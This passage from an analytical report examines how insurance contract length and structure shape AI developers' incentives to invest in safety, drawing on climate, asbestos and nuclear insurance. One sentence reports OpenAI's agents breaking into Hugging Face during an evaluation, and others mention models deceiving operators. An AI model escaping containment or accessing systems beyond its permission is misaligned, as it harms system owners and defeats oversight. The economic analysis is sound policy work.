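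If the insurer can see the effort, the best contract charges everyone the same in the second period, because the insurer can require the effort. If it can't see the effort, it has to charge high-risk customers more than low-risk ones to give them a reason to make it. For a buyer that cares only about its average costs, the difference between the two premiums must be at least the cost of the effort divided by the increase in the chance of being low-risk. Suppose the effort costs a developer $4m and raises that chance from 40% to 80%. The premiums must then differ by at least $10m. If they differ by only $6m, the effort saves the developer an average of $2.4m, which is less than it costs, so the developer won't make it.

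Bourlès had health and unemployment insurance in mind, so applying the model to AI developers is an inference. It fits in one important way, because an insurer can hardly see how much effort a developer puts into making its next AI model controllable. A long contract that guaranteed the developer the same premium whatever happened would remove the financial reason for that effort.

The results for the slow safeguard depend heavily on the contract's terms. In the table, the discount has a 90% chance of surviving each renewal, however far apart the renewals are. In the middle column, the insurer cuts the premium as soon as the risk falls, even mid-contract. In the last column, it fixes the premium at the start of each contract, based on the risk at that time.

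| Length of each contract | Value if the premium follows the risk | Value if the premium is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $16.5m | $16.5m |
| Three years | $24.8m | $24.8m |
| Five years | $27.4m | $16.9m |
| Ten years | $29.3m | Nothing |

With a fixed five-year premium, the developer gets no discount until the sixth year, so the contract is hardly better than five separate annual policies. A fixed ten-year premium gives it no discount at all. With three-year contracts, the discounts almost cover the $25m cost, because a renewal in the example happens to fall just as the safeguard starts to work.

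The three-year figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that a developer has the same 10% risk of losing the discount after three years as after one. If reasons to withdraw the discount instead build up at 10% a year, and the insurer acts on them when the contract ends, the figure falls from $24.8m to $18.1m.

Ben-Shahar and Logue point out in their article for the Cato Institute that a fixed premium gives the insurer more reason to improve safety, because the insurer gains most from any fall in risk after it has issued the policy. The longer the premium stays fixed, the longer the insurer keeps the saving. Fixed premiums would therefore suit safeguards that insurers choose and pay for, such as inspections, while annual repricing suits those that depend on the developer's own efforts. Since developers understand their models far better than insurers do, preserving the developers' incentive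 is probably more valuable. Economists have studied multi-year contracts for property insurance, where the hazards change much more slowly.

### Rivals that take the safer customer

Suppose an insurer spends $6m sending engineers to help a developer, and they halve the yearly chance of a full $2bn claim from 0.8% to 0.4%. Expected claims fall from $16m a year to $8m. The engineers finish halfway through the policy year, so the insurer saves $4m before the policy ends. At renewal, a rival that spent nothing on engineers can offer a premium based on the lower risk. The first insurer has to match that price or lose the customer, so it never recovers the remaining $2m it spent.

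Abraham and Schwarcz, who are sceptical of insurance as regulation, raised this problem, and Trout accepts it. He adds that without a mandate, a customer that has become safer might stop buying insurance. A mandate prevents that, but it doesn't stop the customer from switching insurers. If one insurer covered the whole industry, as Trout would like, customers would have no other insurer to switch to, even with annual policies.

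A longer contract would help here. With a premium fixed for three years, the insurer in the example would save $20m from its $6m investment before any rival could compete for the developer. Premiums that start high and then fall also give customers a reason to stay. Hendel and Lizzeri (2003), whose work Bourlès builds on, found that this makes it harder for rivals to lure away the customers who turn out to be low-risk. A young company short of cash would struggle to pay the higher early premiums, though.

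Rival insurers may not be able to see that the engineers succeeded. The first insurer can then keep the developer as a customer without cutting the price by much, which protects the insurer's investment but gives the developer little reward for its own part in the work.

Some safety work benefits competitors even if no customer switches. A fire insurer that pays for a sprinkler in one house also protects the house next door, which a rival may insure. Likewise, if an insurer paid for research on containing AI agents, developers insured elsewhere could use the results. A longer contract would not prevent this. Trout cites Kirchgässner's study of public housing insurers in Switzerland as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. But those insurers are public bodies and may care about prevention for reasons other than profit.

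Insurers have sometimes solved the problem by sharing the work. In response to a rise in malpractice premiums in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project, which studied confidential claims to find out what was going wrong in operating theatres. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

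Some of that must be due to better equipment and training rather than the project. But malpractice insurers supported safety work that took decades, even though their policies usually run for a year. Similarly, many US motor policies last only six months, yet the crash-test institute that insurers fund has kept pressing carmakers to improve their designs. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from the late 1990s, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the institute's ratings.

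In both cases insurers shared the cost, so it mattered less which insurer had the customer the next year. Both also involved accidents that happen often enough to study. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers have less to lose from pooling data than cyber insurers did, because AI data goes out of date within months and much of it would not help an attacker. They still expect insurers to keep their data to themselves unless someone brings them together. Cyber insurers did not set up a major data-sharing partnership until 2021, more than twenty years after the first cyber policies.

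### A model trained in 2027 that first does harm in 2030

Suppose a developer trains and releases a model in 2027 but skips some expensive tests that would have revealed a fault. The model works well until September 2030, when the fault causes an accident at a chemical plant. The victims sue in March 2031. By then the developer has changed insurers several times.

If a developer skips safety tests in 2027, the resulting harm may not occur until 2030, and the claim may not be filed until 2031. The 2030 insurer pays if the developer buys occurrence policies, and the 2031 insurer pays if it buys claims-made policies and the 2031 policy covers conduct from 2027. Under either standard type of policy, the 2027 insurer doesn't pay, although 2027 was the only year in which anyone could have insisted on the tests.

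| | The developer is still in business | The developer closed in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence policies | The insurer of 2030 pays | No insurer pays |
| Claims-made policies that reach back to 2027 | The insurer of 2031 pays | No insurer pays, unless the developer bought extra time to report claims |
| Claims-made policies that reach back only to 2029 | No insurer pays | No insurer pays |

The 2027 insurer might still care if it expected to keep the developer as a customer. But it would know that it could raise the price or stop covering the developer before 2030 if the model began to look dangerous, whereas the developer could not shed the risk from its old model so easily.

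A five-year occurrence policy bought in 2027 would cover the accident, so a longer term helps here. But it helps only with delays shorter than the term, and a harm in 2033 would raise the same difficulty.

Claims-made cover can also leave a developer uninsured for some claims if it merges with another company. Halbreich, the lawyer Help Net Security interviewed, describes "straddle" claims, which concern conduct both before and after a merger. The acquired company customarily buys an extension, known as tail or run-off cover, for claims about its conduct before the merger, and its new owner buys a separate policy for later conduct. The extension often excludes any claim that involves conduct after the merger, and the new policy may exclude any claim that involves conduct before it. If another company had bought the developer in 2029, the victims might have alleged both careless training in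 2027 and a failure to warn in 2030, and both insurers could have refused to pay. Halbreich advises companies to read the two policies together before the merger and ensure that one of them explicitly covers such claims.

Suppose the developer published the model's weights in 2027 and closed in 2029. Thousands of copies remain in use, and in September 2030 someone runs one of them at the chemical plant, with the same result. Because the developer has closed, it has no occurrence policy for 2030 and no claims-made policy for 2031. It could have bought run-off cover before it closed, but a failing company has little money and little reason to spend it on future victims. The victims can try to sue the plant that ran the model, but the plant's insurer may have excluded AI from its cover.

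Strict liability makes no difference in this case. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would keep the developer liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after it published the weights, but victims can't collect much from a company that has shut down.

Publishing weights is also hard to undo. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can correct or withdraw it, and the model would normally go offline if the company closed. Published weights may do harm for a decade, but an insurer with a one-year policy has to price only the first year. If it expects the release to cause $1m of harm during the current policy and $10m in each of the next five years, it will charge for the $1m. A developer that plans to stay in business can expect to pay for the other $50m through later premiums, but one that expects to close will never pay for it.

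### What happened with asbestos

The best-known long-tail claims concern asbestos, a fibrous mineral once common in insulation. Workers breathed it in during the 1950s and 1960s, fell ill, and sued decades later. Most liability policies at the time were occurrence policies, so insurers had to pay for exposures from decades earlier.

The asbestos began to do its damage while the old policies were in force, whereas at the chemical plant nothing went wrong for three years. An AI system could also start causing harm during the policy year. If a lending model began wrongly refusing loans in 2027 and nobody noticed until 2035, the insurer that sold the 2027 occurrence policy could have to pay for that year's refusals. That insurer therefore has a stake in how the developer behaves in 2027, even though its policy lasts only a year.

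Asbestos shows that such a stake may not be enough. The insurers of the 1950s stood to lose enormous sums, yet this did not prevent the exposures. Trout explains why their usual methods work badly when claims take so long to arrive:

- A deductible is useless if the company that should pay it no longer exists.
- Raising a company's premium after a claim teaches it little if the conduct was twenty years ago.
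- The insurer may not be able to find out which company caused the harm, or what it did wrong.
- An underwriter may sell the cover too cheaply to bring in business, and leave the losses to a successor.

A company's owners can exploit the same delay by taking out the profits while business is good and leaving too little for the people who sue later. Trout concludes that the judgment-proof problem is especially serious for long-tail claims. Insurers could therefore do a lot of good in these cases by making companies more careful, but these are also the cases where they find that hardest to do.

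Asbestos insurers already had a long-term financial interest, but they lacked timely evidence about which customers were doing harm. Lengthening their policies from one year to five would not have changed much, because the disease took decades to appear. An AI insurer would probably get evidence sooner, since developers keep logs and many faults come to light within months. But if the logs are missing or secret, the insurer could also lack timely evidence.

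Claims-made policies protect insurers from this kind of surprise because, once claims start to arrive, an insurer can charge more at the next renewal or stop offering the cover. This makes liability insurance easier to sell, but it leaves the policyholder, and eventually the victims, with more of the long-term risk. This is why Halbreich urges AI companies to push their retroactive dates back as far as they can and never to let their cover lapse.

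### Weil's case for annual policies

In July 2026, Weil defended annual policies against a different complaint from some critics, that insurers can't write a policy lasting several years for a technology that changes fundamentally within months. He replied that they don't need to, because businesses already buy liability insurance a year at a time and insurers adjust the premium as the business changes.

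His example is workers' compensation, which pays for employees' work-related injuries and illnesses. The insurer bases the premium on the employer's estimate of its payroll and corrects the premium at the end of the year. If an employer expects a payroll of $10m and pays $2 per $100 of payroll, the premium is $200,000. If the payroll turns out to be $12m, the employer owes another $40,000.

He argues that AI insurance would work the same way. Each policy would cover the whole developer, so a new version of a model would not need new insurance, and routine monitoring would be enough for ordinary updates. A big change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a fresh assessment, as big changes already do in other commercial insurance. The insurer's capital stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, so the insurer has reason to keep monitoring the developer between assessments,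 and it can make continued cover conditional on the developer fixing any problem it finds.

This is a good answer to the complaint about pace, and some people think even a year is too long. Trout and colleagues warn that a customer's risk will change substantially before a policy is renewed, as the customer alters its AI systems and adopts new safeguards or fails to. They suggest basing premiums on how much a company uses its AI, much as some motor insurers track how people drive. They would also make payouts depend on the customer following standards that change as fast as the technology. Weil is one of the report's many authors, who did not all endorse every claim in it.

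A one-year policy can be too long to price accurately and too short to make the insurer care about distant harm. A contract can set how often the insurer changes its price separately from how long it remains liable. For example, it could allow monthly repricing and still make the insurer pay for harm that appeared ten years later.

Weil's argument also partly answers the worry about slow safeguards, although he doesn't present it for that purpose. Because each policy covers the whole developer, an insurer in 2030 has to take on the risks of a model trained in 2027. A developer that looks ahead will know that a dangerous model means higher premiums later. If future insurers measure the developer's current risk accurately, an old safeguard that still works will lower the premium, even if they don't know which safeguards the developer bought or when.

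For this to work, the developer has to survive, expect to keep buying insurance, and trust future insurers to notice that it has become safer. The largest developers can reasonably expect to survive, and a mandate would keep them buying insurance, at least while the law lasts. Whether they can trust insurers to notice depends on the safeguard. An inspector in 2031 can check who has access to a model's weights, so a developer could count on some credit for restricting access. It would be much harder to show that years of research had made a model less likely to deceive its operators. A developer that expected no credit for that research would have no insurance reason to begin it.

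Reassessing a new training run doesn't fully solve the problem either. The insurer would examine the developer at the right time, just before its most important decisions, but it would mainly look for losses that could occur before the policy ended. Some losses can occur that soon. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so an insurer covering that year would have had a direct interest in how well OpenAI contained them. It would have had much less interest in what the finished model might do three years after its release.

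Annual policies therefore encourage slow safeguards only if developers plan ahead. This is in tension with one of Trout's reasons for mandatory insurance, that a premium would give overconfident developers an immediate bill. An annual policy does this for harm that appears within the year. For harm that takes longer, the bill comes later, and overconfident developers, who most need the warning, are the least likely to plan for it.

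Trout's narrow version of the mandate would apply only to developers at the very frontier. A company that fell behind its rivals in 2029 might be free to stop buying insurance, even if millions of people were still using the model it trained in 2027.

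## What climate and disaster insurance shows about longer contracts

Economists have studied longer insurance contracts most closely for homes exposed to floods, hurricanes and earthquakes. Home insurance mainly covers the owner's losses, not harm to others, but one-year policies create the same problem for safeguards that take years to pay off. A stronger roof costs money now and may not prevent any damage for twenty years, while the insurer promises a discount for only one year.

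### Why owners leave their homes unprotected

Few people who live in dangerous places pay to protect their homes. In a 1974 survey of more than 1,000 homeowners in California's earthquake zones, only 12% had taken any protective measure. In a 1989 survey of 3,500 homeowners in four Californian counties, between 5% and 9% had. After the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, 83% of 1,100 adults surveyed along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts had done nothing to strengthen their homes.

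Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2010) collect these surveys in *Long-Term Property Insurance* and offer an explanation. Many people think a disaster is so unlikely that they ignore it, and a small yearly discount looks unattractive beside a large bill for building work.

Owners also have good reason to doubt that a discount will last. The average home insurance premium in Florida doubled from $723 at the start of 2002 to $1,465 in early 2007. In January 2009 the insurer State Farm said it would leave the state, which would have forced 806,000 households to find new cover. It stayed after the regulator let it drop 125,000 policies and raise its premiums by nearly 15%.

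Customers leave too. *Single-Year and Multi-year Insurance Policies in a Competitive Market* (Kleindorfer, Kunreuther and Ou-Yang, 2012) reports that, of the new policies the US government's flood insurance programme sold between 2001 and 2009, 74% were still in force after one year and only 36% after five. People often buy flood insurance after a flood and drop it after a few years without one. They then no longer pay a premium that a safeguard could reduce.

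### A policy attached to the house

Jaffee and his co-authors propose home insurance policies that last 5, 10 or 20 years and are tied to the house, so that a buyer takes over the seller's policy at the same price. The premium could be fixed for the whole term or change at set intervals according to a published index of the risk. The owner could also take out a long-term loan for protective work and repay it from the savings on the premium.

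They illustrate the idea with a house that would suffer damage of 100 in a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 20% in the first year. At the end of that year, everyone learns whether the chance in the second year is 10% or 30%, and experts think the higher figure has a 60% chance of being right. Insurers compete, so premiums equal expected losses.

An owner who buys annual policies pays 20 in the first year and either 10 or 30 in the second. A two-year policy costs 21 each year. The expected total is 42 for both options, so any owner who dislikes uncertainty prefers the two-year policy.

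But if the second-year risk turned out to be low, owners would want to cancel the two-year policy and buy an annual one for 10. The insurer would be left with customers who paid 21 for cover that cost 30. The model therefore includes a cancellation fee of 11, the amount an owner would save by leaving.

Now suppose the owner can spend 15 on work that reduces the damage from a disaster by 45. The work saves 9 in premiums in the first year and an average of 9.9 in the second, so it is worth doing. But an owner who looks only one year ahead compares the saving of 9 with the cost of 15 and does not do the work.

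The two-year policy doesn't solve this problem by itself, because it would reduce the premium by 9.45 a year, which is less than 15. A loan works better. Ignoring interest, the owner would repay 7.5 a year, and even an annual policy saves more than that in the first year.

A longer policy helps owners who plan ahead but don't trust the insurer. In the example, such an owner needs to be at least 61% sure of getting the second year's discount before the work is worth paying for, and a two-year contract guarantees that discount.

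Longer policies might still help short-sighted owners indirectly. Jaffee and colleagues cite a study in which people found a flood risk much more threatening when researchers described it as a 33% chance over 40 years instead of the equivalent 1% chance next year. A 20-year policy might encourage owners to think about risk over a longer period, though the study didn't measure whether doing so changed what people built.

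### The comparison with mortgages

Almost no insurer sells a 20-year home policy. Jaffee and colleagues argue that this doesn't prove the idea is impractical, because long mortgages were once rare too.

Before the Great Depression, American banks usually lent to homebuyers for one to four years, with the whole sum due at the end. Banks routinely renewed these loans, so the short term seemed harmless. When depositors withdrew their money in the Depression, the banks demanded repayment instead of renewing. Many borrowers defaulted, and the sales of their homes drove prices down and led to further defaults.

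In 1933 the federal government set up an agency that converted failing mortgages into longer loans with fixed payments. From 1934 another agency insured long mortgages against default, and private insurers re-entered that business in 1956. Jaffee and colleagues think it plausible that the government introduced standard long-term mortgages at least twenty years sooner than the market would have alone. They suggest that the federal flood programme could likewise test long-term insurance. The programme had more than 5.5 million policies in 2008. It sets its own prices nationally and has US Treasury backing.

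Maynard and Ranger (2011), in *What role for ‘long-term’ insurance in adaptation?*, argue that mortgages are a poor comparison for long-term insurance. They write that most mortgages have floating interest rates and that fixed rates rarely last more than five years, which describes Britain better than the United States, where 30-year fixed rates are common. Their better objection is that a mortgage usually becomes safer for the lender over time, because the borrower repays the loan and the house tends to gain value. A home insurer could face the full loss in any year, and in many places the risk is growing.

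The history of mortgages is still a useful warning for a mandate that relies on annual policies. Borrowers suddenly lost their homes, and safe developers could lose the right to operate just as suddenly if insurers refused to renew their policies in a crisis.

### Who would buy a longer policy

Kleindorfer and colleagues model in more detail which policies people would choose in a competitive market. Their model has 1,000 homeowners who face the same risk but differ slightly in how much they dislike it. Sellers of annual policies can change their prices and drop customers when the cost of reinsurance changes, while sellers of two-year policies can do neither.

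In the base case, both policies cost 40,705 in the first year, about twice the expected loss of 20,000. In the second year, the premium for the annual policy either falls to 39,530 or rises to 41,857. If it rises, all customers with that policy drop their insurance.

The table gives first-year choices in the base case and after three separate changes.

| | Two-year policy | Annual policy | Uninsured |
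|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 580 | 220 | 200 |
| Two-year policies cost half as much to market | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Losses at different homes are more closely connected | 90 | 279 | 631 |
| Owners are about 1% more averse to risk | 722 | 154 | 124 |

The numbers vary so much because the homeowners are nearly identical, so a small change in price or attitude makes many of them switch to the same option. The direction of each effect is more informative than its size. Longer policies do well when they are cheaper to sell and when buyers want stability, but they do badly when many customers tend to suffer losses together, because the insurer then needs more reinsurance and can't reduce its business when reinsurance becomes expensive.

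It is uncertain whether longer policies would be much cheaper to sell. Insurers would spend less on replacing customers who leave. But insurers interviewed for a 2010 Association of British Insurers study, cited by Maynard and Ranger, expected only marginal savings on administration, because they would still need to contact customers every year and review the risk regularly.

Experiments also suggest that many people like longer policies. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015), in *Demand for fixed-price multi-year contracts*, ran an online game in which people could insure a house against hurricanes. They assigned 445 adults to eight groups, and each person played 30 rounds. If a hurricane struck in the first period, the one-period premium rose in the second, while the two-period premium stayed fixed. When both policies were priced at the expected loss, more than five times as many people chose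 the two-period policy as the one-period policy. Demand for the two-period policy stayed high when it cost 5% or 10% more than the expected loss.

Offering a longer policy also persuaded more people to insure. Kleindorfer and colleagues report that about 62% of participants bought insurance when the only policies available were annual and fairly priced. When the researchers added a two-year policy that cost 5% more, 73% bought insurance, and most of them chose the longer policy.

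*Demand for Multi-Year Catastrophe Insurance Contracts* (Dudek, Ulm and Noy, 2021) found a weaker preference in an experiment with 413 people from New Zealand and Australia. Each participant played six two-year rounds with a house worth 500,000 in the game's currency. Every year there was a 10% chance of a disaster that destroyed half the house's value. For 150 of the participants, a one-year policy cost its expected payout of 25,000. A two-year policy cost 26,250 a year and automatically covered any increase in the house's value. The other 263 participants paid 40% of these prices.

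Across all rounds, participants chose the two-year policy 44% of the time and two annual policies 26% of the time. They insured for just one of the two years in 12% of rounds and not at all in 18%. The preference for the two-year policy may have been weaker than in the hurricane game because the annual premium didn't rise after a disaster, so a fixed price offered less protection.

The share of rounds without any insurance was 20% at full price and 15% at the subsidised price, and the steep discount had no statistically significant effect overall. Deciding whether to insure is different from deciding whether to strengthen a roof, but the result is a reason to doubt that people respond strongly to small changes in premiums.

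Some people also pay extra for stable premiums in real insurance markets. Hendel and Lizzeri compared 150 life insurance contracts and found that policies with premiums fixed for several years cost more in total than a series of annual ones, but people still bought them. However, in a 2009 survey by the Association of British Insurers, only 43% of respondents were interested in multi-year home insurance, and 97% of those thought it should cost no more than an annual policy.

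### Whether longer policies lead to more protection

None of these experiments tested whether people with longer policies take better care of their homes, because participants could insure the house but not strengthen it. Kleindorfer and colleagues leave protective spending to future research, although they expect a guaranteed discount to encourage it. The evidence that people want longer contracts is fairly good, but the claim that such contracts make homes safer rests mainly on theory.

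In the study by Dudek and colleagues, participants with annual policies could pay a small fee to have the house revalued after the first year, so that a second annual policy would cover its full value. About 40% of those who bought a policy for the second year didn't pay the fee. The two-year policy spared people this decision, which suggests that a longer contract can improve cover by leaving customers with fewer decisions. The result isn't evidence that the same customers would arrange building work.

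Maynard and Ranger doubt that policies of a realistic length would encourage much protection. Their example is water-resistant plaster that costs £2,900 and saves £3,400 in an extreme flood. If such a flood comes on average once in 10 years, the plaster reduces expected losses by £340 a year and pays for itself in 8.5 years. If the flood comes once in 30 years, the plaster takes 25.5 years to pay for itself.

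In the British survey, about 40% of the people interested in longer policies wanted at most three years and another 40% wanted at most five. Contracts in the European Union have historically been enforceable for only up to five years. Maynard and Ranger conclude that a three-to-five-year policy may be hardly better than an annual one at encouraging such work. That conclusion is slightly too strict, because an owner who thinks renewal is likely doesn't need a contract that lasts until the plaster has paid for itself. But for the once-in-30-years flood, the owner would still have to rely on about four renewals of a five-year policy.

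A long policy also does no good if its price doesn't reflect the risk. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, Florida's state-owned insurer offered subsidised premiums in high-risk areas and undercut private companies. *The Role of Insurance in Reducing Losses from Extreme Events* (2016) cites this as an example of insurance failing to inform people about their risk or reward them for reducing it. If those policies had run for 20 years, they would have locked in the misleading prices for that long.

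Florida has also tried to secure discounts without changing the length of policies. Its rules require insurers to reduce premiums for homes with specified protection against wind. The rules also set the size of the discounts and provide for inspections. An owner who changes insurers should therefore still get the discount. Maynard and Ranger note suggestions that the scheme has distorted the insurance market. A regulator that sets discounts too high forces insurers to cut premiums by more than the protection saves them.

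They conclude that most of the benefit in proposals for long-term insurance comes from the accompanying measures, especially risk-based premiums and loans attached to the property. The two-year example supports this conclusion when the obstacle is short-sightedness. But a longer contract or a rule like Florida's can address owners' fear of losing the discount, which a loan can't do.

### What a longer promise costs the insurer

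Kleindorfer and colleagues argue that a longer policy spreads risk over time, with good years offsetting bad ones, much as having more customers spreads risk across houses. But the insurer has to survive a bad year before it can collect premiums in the good ones, so a longer policy can require more capital.

Maynard, who worked at Lloyd's, and Ranger simulated the cost of a policy whose premium covers expected claims, expenses and a capital charge. They assumed that claims average 9 a year and expenses 1, that the risk never changes, and that the insurer must have a 99.5% chance of staying solvent throughout the policy.

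A ten-year policy required over 50% more capital at the start than a one-year policy. Its annual premium was about 5.5% higher, assuming that investors demanded an annual return of 12% for a ten-year commitment and 10% for a one-year commitment. The premium rose much less than the capital because most of the premium paid for claims and expenses.

If the insurer only had to be solvent when the policy ended, it could pay earlier claims from later premiums. The extra capital would then level off at about 30%, and the premium would begin to fall for policies longer than about eight years. Families with flooded homes can't wait for later premiums to come in, so Maynard and Ranger consider the stricter test more realistic.

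Costs rise further when the risk may change. Maynard and Ranger cite a study of Dutch flood insurance that allowed for climate change and economic growth. Expected claims could be about 80% higher over five years, and about 140% higher over fifteen, than an insurer would calculate if it assumed a stable risk. The insurer would also charge for its uncertainty about repair costs, court rulings, taxes and the price of reinsurance.

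A fixed price also prevents insurers from raising premiums to rebuild their funds after a disaster. Homeowners in Florida complained about such increases, but Maynard and Ranger regard them as a way to relieve financial pressure on insurers. Without them, insurers would need to hold more money from the start. Premiums that adjust during the contract would reduce that need, but they would also remove some of the certainty that makes a longer policy attractive.

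### Long promises that insurers have already made

Long guarantees can go badly wrong, as they did for British life insurers. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, many sold pension savings plans that guaranteed the rate at which customers could convert their savings into a lifelong income. Interest rates were often above 10%, so the guarantees seemed cheap. Interest rates then fell sharply and people lived longer. Over 30 years, age-adjusted death rates fell by 49% for men and 41% for women. Insurers had to set aside tens of billions of pounds to meet the guarantees, which contributed to the financial troubles of Equitable Life, Britain's oldest life insurer.

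Those insurers had detailed records of deaths and decades of experience with interest rates. An insurer that fixed its price for AI liability coverage for ten years would know far less about the losses it was promising to cover.

Longer property policies have worked well enough in some business markets to remain common. A European Commission inquiry in 2007 found that commercial property contracts typically lasted 12 months across the EU, but averaged six to eight years in Austria, Italy, the Netherlands and Slovenia. Some wealthy individuals have home policies of about three years. Maynard and Ranger think longer contracts suit such customers better because their premiums are large enough to pay for a careful study of each risk.

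These markets could provide better evidence than a laboratory game. Researchers could compare spending on fire protection at similar factories in Austria and in a country with annual contracts. Maynard and Ranger cite no such comparison, but they report the Commission's concern that long contracts made it harder for new insurers to enter the market, which could raise prices.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

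A house stays in one place, and specialist firms model the storms and floods that might hit it. The roof that an inspector approves in 2027 will probably still be there in 2032. An AI developer may replace its main model several times during a three-year policy, so an inspection on the first day gives the insurer much less information about the risk on the last day.

This affects the cost of a longer AI policy more than the house insurance simulation suggests. The capital charge is only about 7% of the one-year premium in that simulation, but 94% in the earlier example of a developer with a $2bn limit and a 0.5% yearly chance of a full claim. Anything that increases the capital behind an AI policy will therefore raise its price substantially.

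When the risk is stable and very low, a longer term may not require more capital. If a developer's chance of a full claim stays at 0.5% a year, the chance of two such claims in three years is below one in 10,000. The insurer can therefore back a three-year policy with the same $2bn it would need for a one-year policy, even if the limit renews in full each year.

Suppose the insurer fears that the chance of a full claim could be 2% in the first year, 5% in the second and 10% in the third, and prices for all three. The chance of at least two full claims is about 0.8%, more than a once-in-200-years standard allows, so the insurer needs $4bn. The table uses the earlier capital charge of 8% and ignores expenses and the premiums already collected.

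| | Average expected claims per year | Capital | Average yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual policies, risk stays at 0.5% | $10m | $2bn | $170m |
| Three-year policy, risk stays at 0.5% | $10m | $2bn | $170m |
| Annual policies, risk might reach 10% | $113m | $2bn | $273m |
| Three-year policy, risk might reach 10% | $113m | $4bn | $433m |

Fear of rising risk makes both kinds of policy more expensive, but the three-year promise adds another $160m a year. An annual insurer can decide after a claim whether to find another $2bn, and can lower its price if the feared increase in risk never comes. The three-year insurer has already promised the extra $2bn. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why uncertainty about future models is a more serious obstacle to long AI policies than the length of the promise alone.

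A homeowner can strengthen or neglect a house but can't cause a hurricane, whereas an AI developer can also increase the hazard itself. With a premium fixed for five years, a developer could start a much riskier training run in the second year and pay nothing extra. The adjustable policies that Jaffee and colleagues describe wouldn't help much, because their index has to depend on outside facts that neither side can manipulate. Such an index can track sea levels, and for AI it might track the general abilities of new models, but it wouldn't measure how carefully a particular developer tests and contains its own.

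Most of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on people other than the developer. Homeowners have a personal reason to protect their houses even without an insurance discount, yet the surveys found that most did little. A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe has less of its own at stake, so the premium has to provide more of the incentive to prevent one. The surveys lend some support to Trout's view that people neglect rare disasters, although a company with a safety department may behave differently from a household.

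The benefits that attract homeowners to longer policies would matter less to the largest developers. A family may pay 5% more to avoid a sudden increase in its premium, but a company with more than $100bn could easily absorb one. A small developer would value stability more but would find it harder to pay for the extra capital. Many AI systems also depend on the same few models, so deployers' losses could be closely correlated. In the model by Kleindorfer and colleagues, demand for longer policies collapsed under that condition.

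A policy attached to a house stays in force when the house is sold. An AI policy would need to do the same to protect people from an old model. If another company buys the developer, it could take over a policy attached to the model. But once the weights are public, there are thousands of copies and no single owner to take over the policy or pay the premium.

Flood insurance also shows that a mandate needs enforcement, whatever the length of the policy. US law requires many homeowners with mortgages in high-risk areas to buy flood insurance. After a flood in northern Vermont in 1998, federal officials found that 84% of affected homeowners in those areas had none, and that the law required 45% of these uninsured owners to have it. Lenders were supposed to enforce the rule, but the government seldom fined them, and they often sold the mortgages to banks in places where people knew little about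 floods. A regulator could easily check whether a handful of frontier developers were insured, but checking thousands of deployers every year would be much harder. Longer policies would at least give deployers fewer chances to let their cover lapse.

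## How nuclear and terrorism insurance combine private cover with collective funds

US nuclear insurers sell policies with no end date, which home insurers rarely do. The risk they cover resembles an AI catastrophe in being rare, potentially enormous and hard to estimate. Congress created the scheme behind these policies in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 to make sure there would be money for victims of a nuclear accident, and to stop the threat of huge claims from keeping private companies out of nuclear power. Making reactors safer was not an aim, so any safety benefit is a by-product.

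### Who pays after a nuclear accident

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, sells each reactor site a private liability policy with a limit of $500m. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large US reactors share the excess equally, whoever caused it. The table uses figures from the July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors.

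| Source of money | Most it would pay for one accident |
|---|---|
| ANI's policy for the site | $500m |
| Owners of 95 reactors, about $158m per reactor | $15bn |
| Surcharge on the owners of up to 5% | $750m |
| Total, which is also the cap on liability | about $16.3bn |

Victims can't sue anyone for losses above the cap. Congress has promised only to decide whether they need more help.

Collecting the full $15bn from the reactors' owners would take more than six years. They owe at most about $24.7m per reactor in any one year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). That comes to about $2.3bn a year for all the reactors together.

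The collective fund is also only a promise by reactor owners to pay, so the judgment-proof problem returns. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* examined this in 2004, when limited liability companies had begun to own reactors. American Nuclear Insurers would cover up to $30m of unpaid contributions after one accident, which is less than a fifth of what a single reactor could owe.

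The sharing rule gives each owner little reason to prevent its own accident. If a site with one reactor causes $8bn of damage, ANI pays $500m and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $7.5bn equally per reactor. The owner that caused the accident pays $79m, about 1% of the harm, which is the same amount every other owner pays per reactor. The rule does give owners a reason to worry about how others run their plants. Owners also have a reason to prevent accidents at their own sites, because an accident could destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars. An AI developer might cause a catastrophe without losing anything comparable.

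At first, taxpayers backed most of the cover. In 1957 private insurers offered $60m per site and the government promised another $500m. Congress added the owners' payments in 1975, and the government's share shrank as more reactors opened. By November 1982 it had fallen to zero for large reactors. The scheme is an encouraging precedent for temporary public support.

That growth in cover came from reactor owners' promises to pay for one another's accidents. No accident has ever used up a private policy, yet after more than sixty years private insurers offer less cover in real terms than they did at the start. According to a 2021 Nuclear Regulatory Commission report to Congress, the original limit of $60m was worth $546m in 2019 dollars, while the limit in 2019 was $450m. The limit rose to $500m in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society, but that increase did not make up for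 inflation.

### A policy that never comes up for renewal

The owner pays a premium every year, but ANI's policy for a site stays in force until someone cancels it or claims use up the limit. It continues while the owner dismantles the plant, and afterwards for as long as used fuel remains on the site. The policy behind the owners' shared payments has no fixed end either. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix I* (2011) lists it as running from 1 August 1977 until cancellation.

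The nuclear pool's policy is an occurrence policy, so claims can arrive decades after the damage. Victims have another ten years to claim if the policy is cancelled, and twenty years from the date of a severe accident. Some people who sued in the decade before the 2021 report blamed radiation from as far back as the 1960s, so a pool that overlooked a leak in 1965 could still be paying for it fifty years later.

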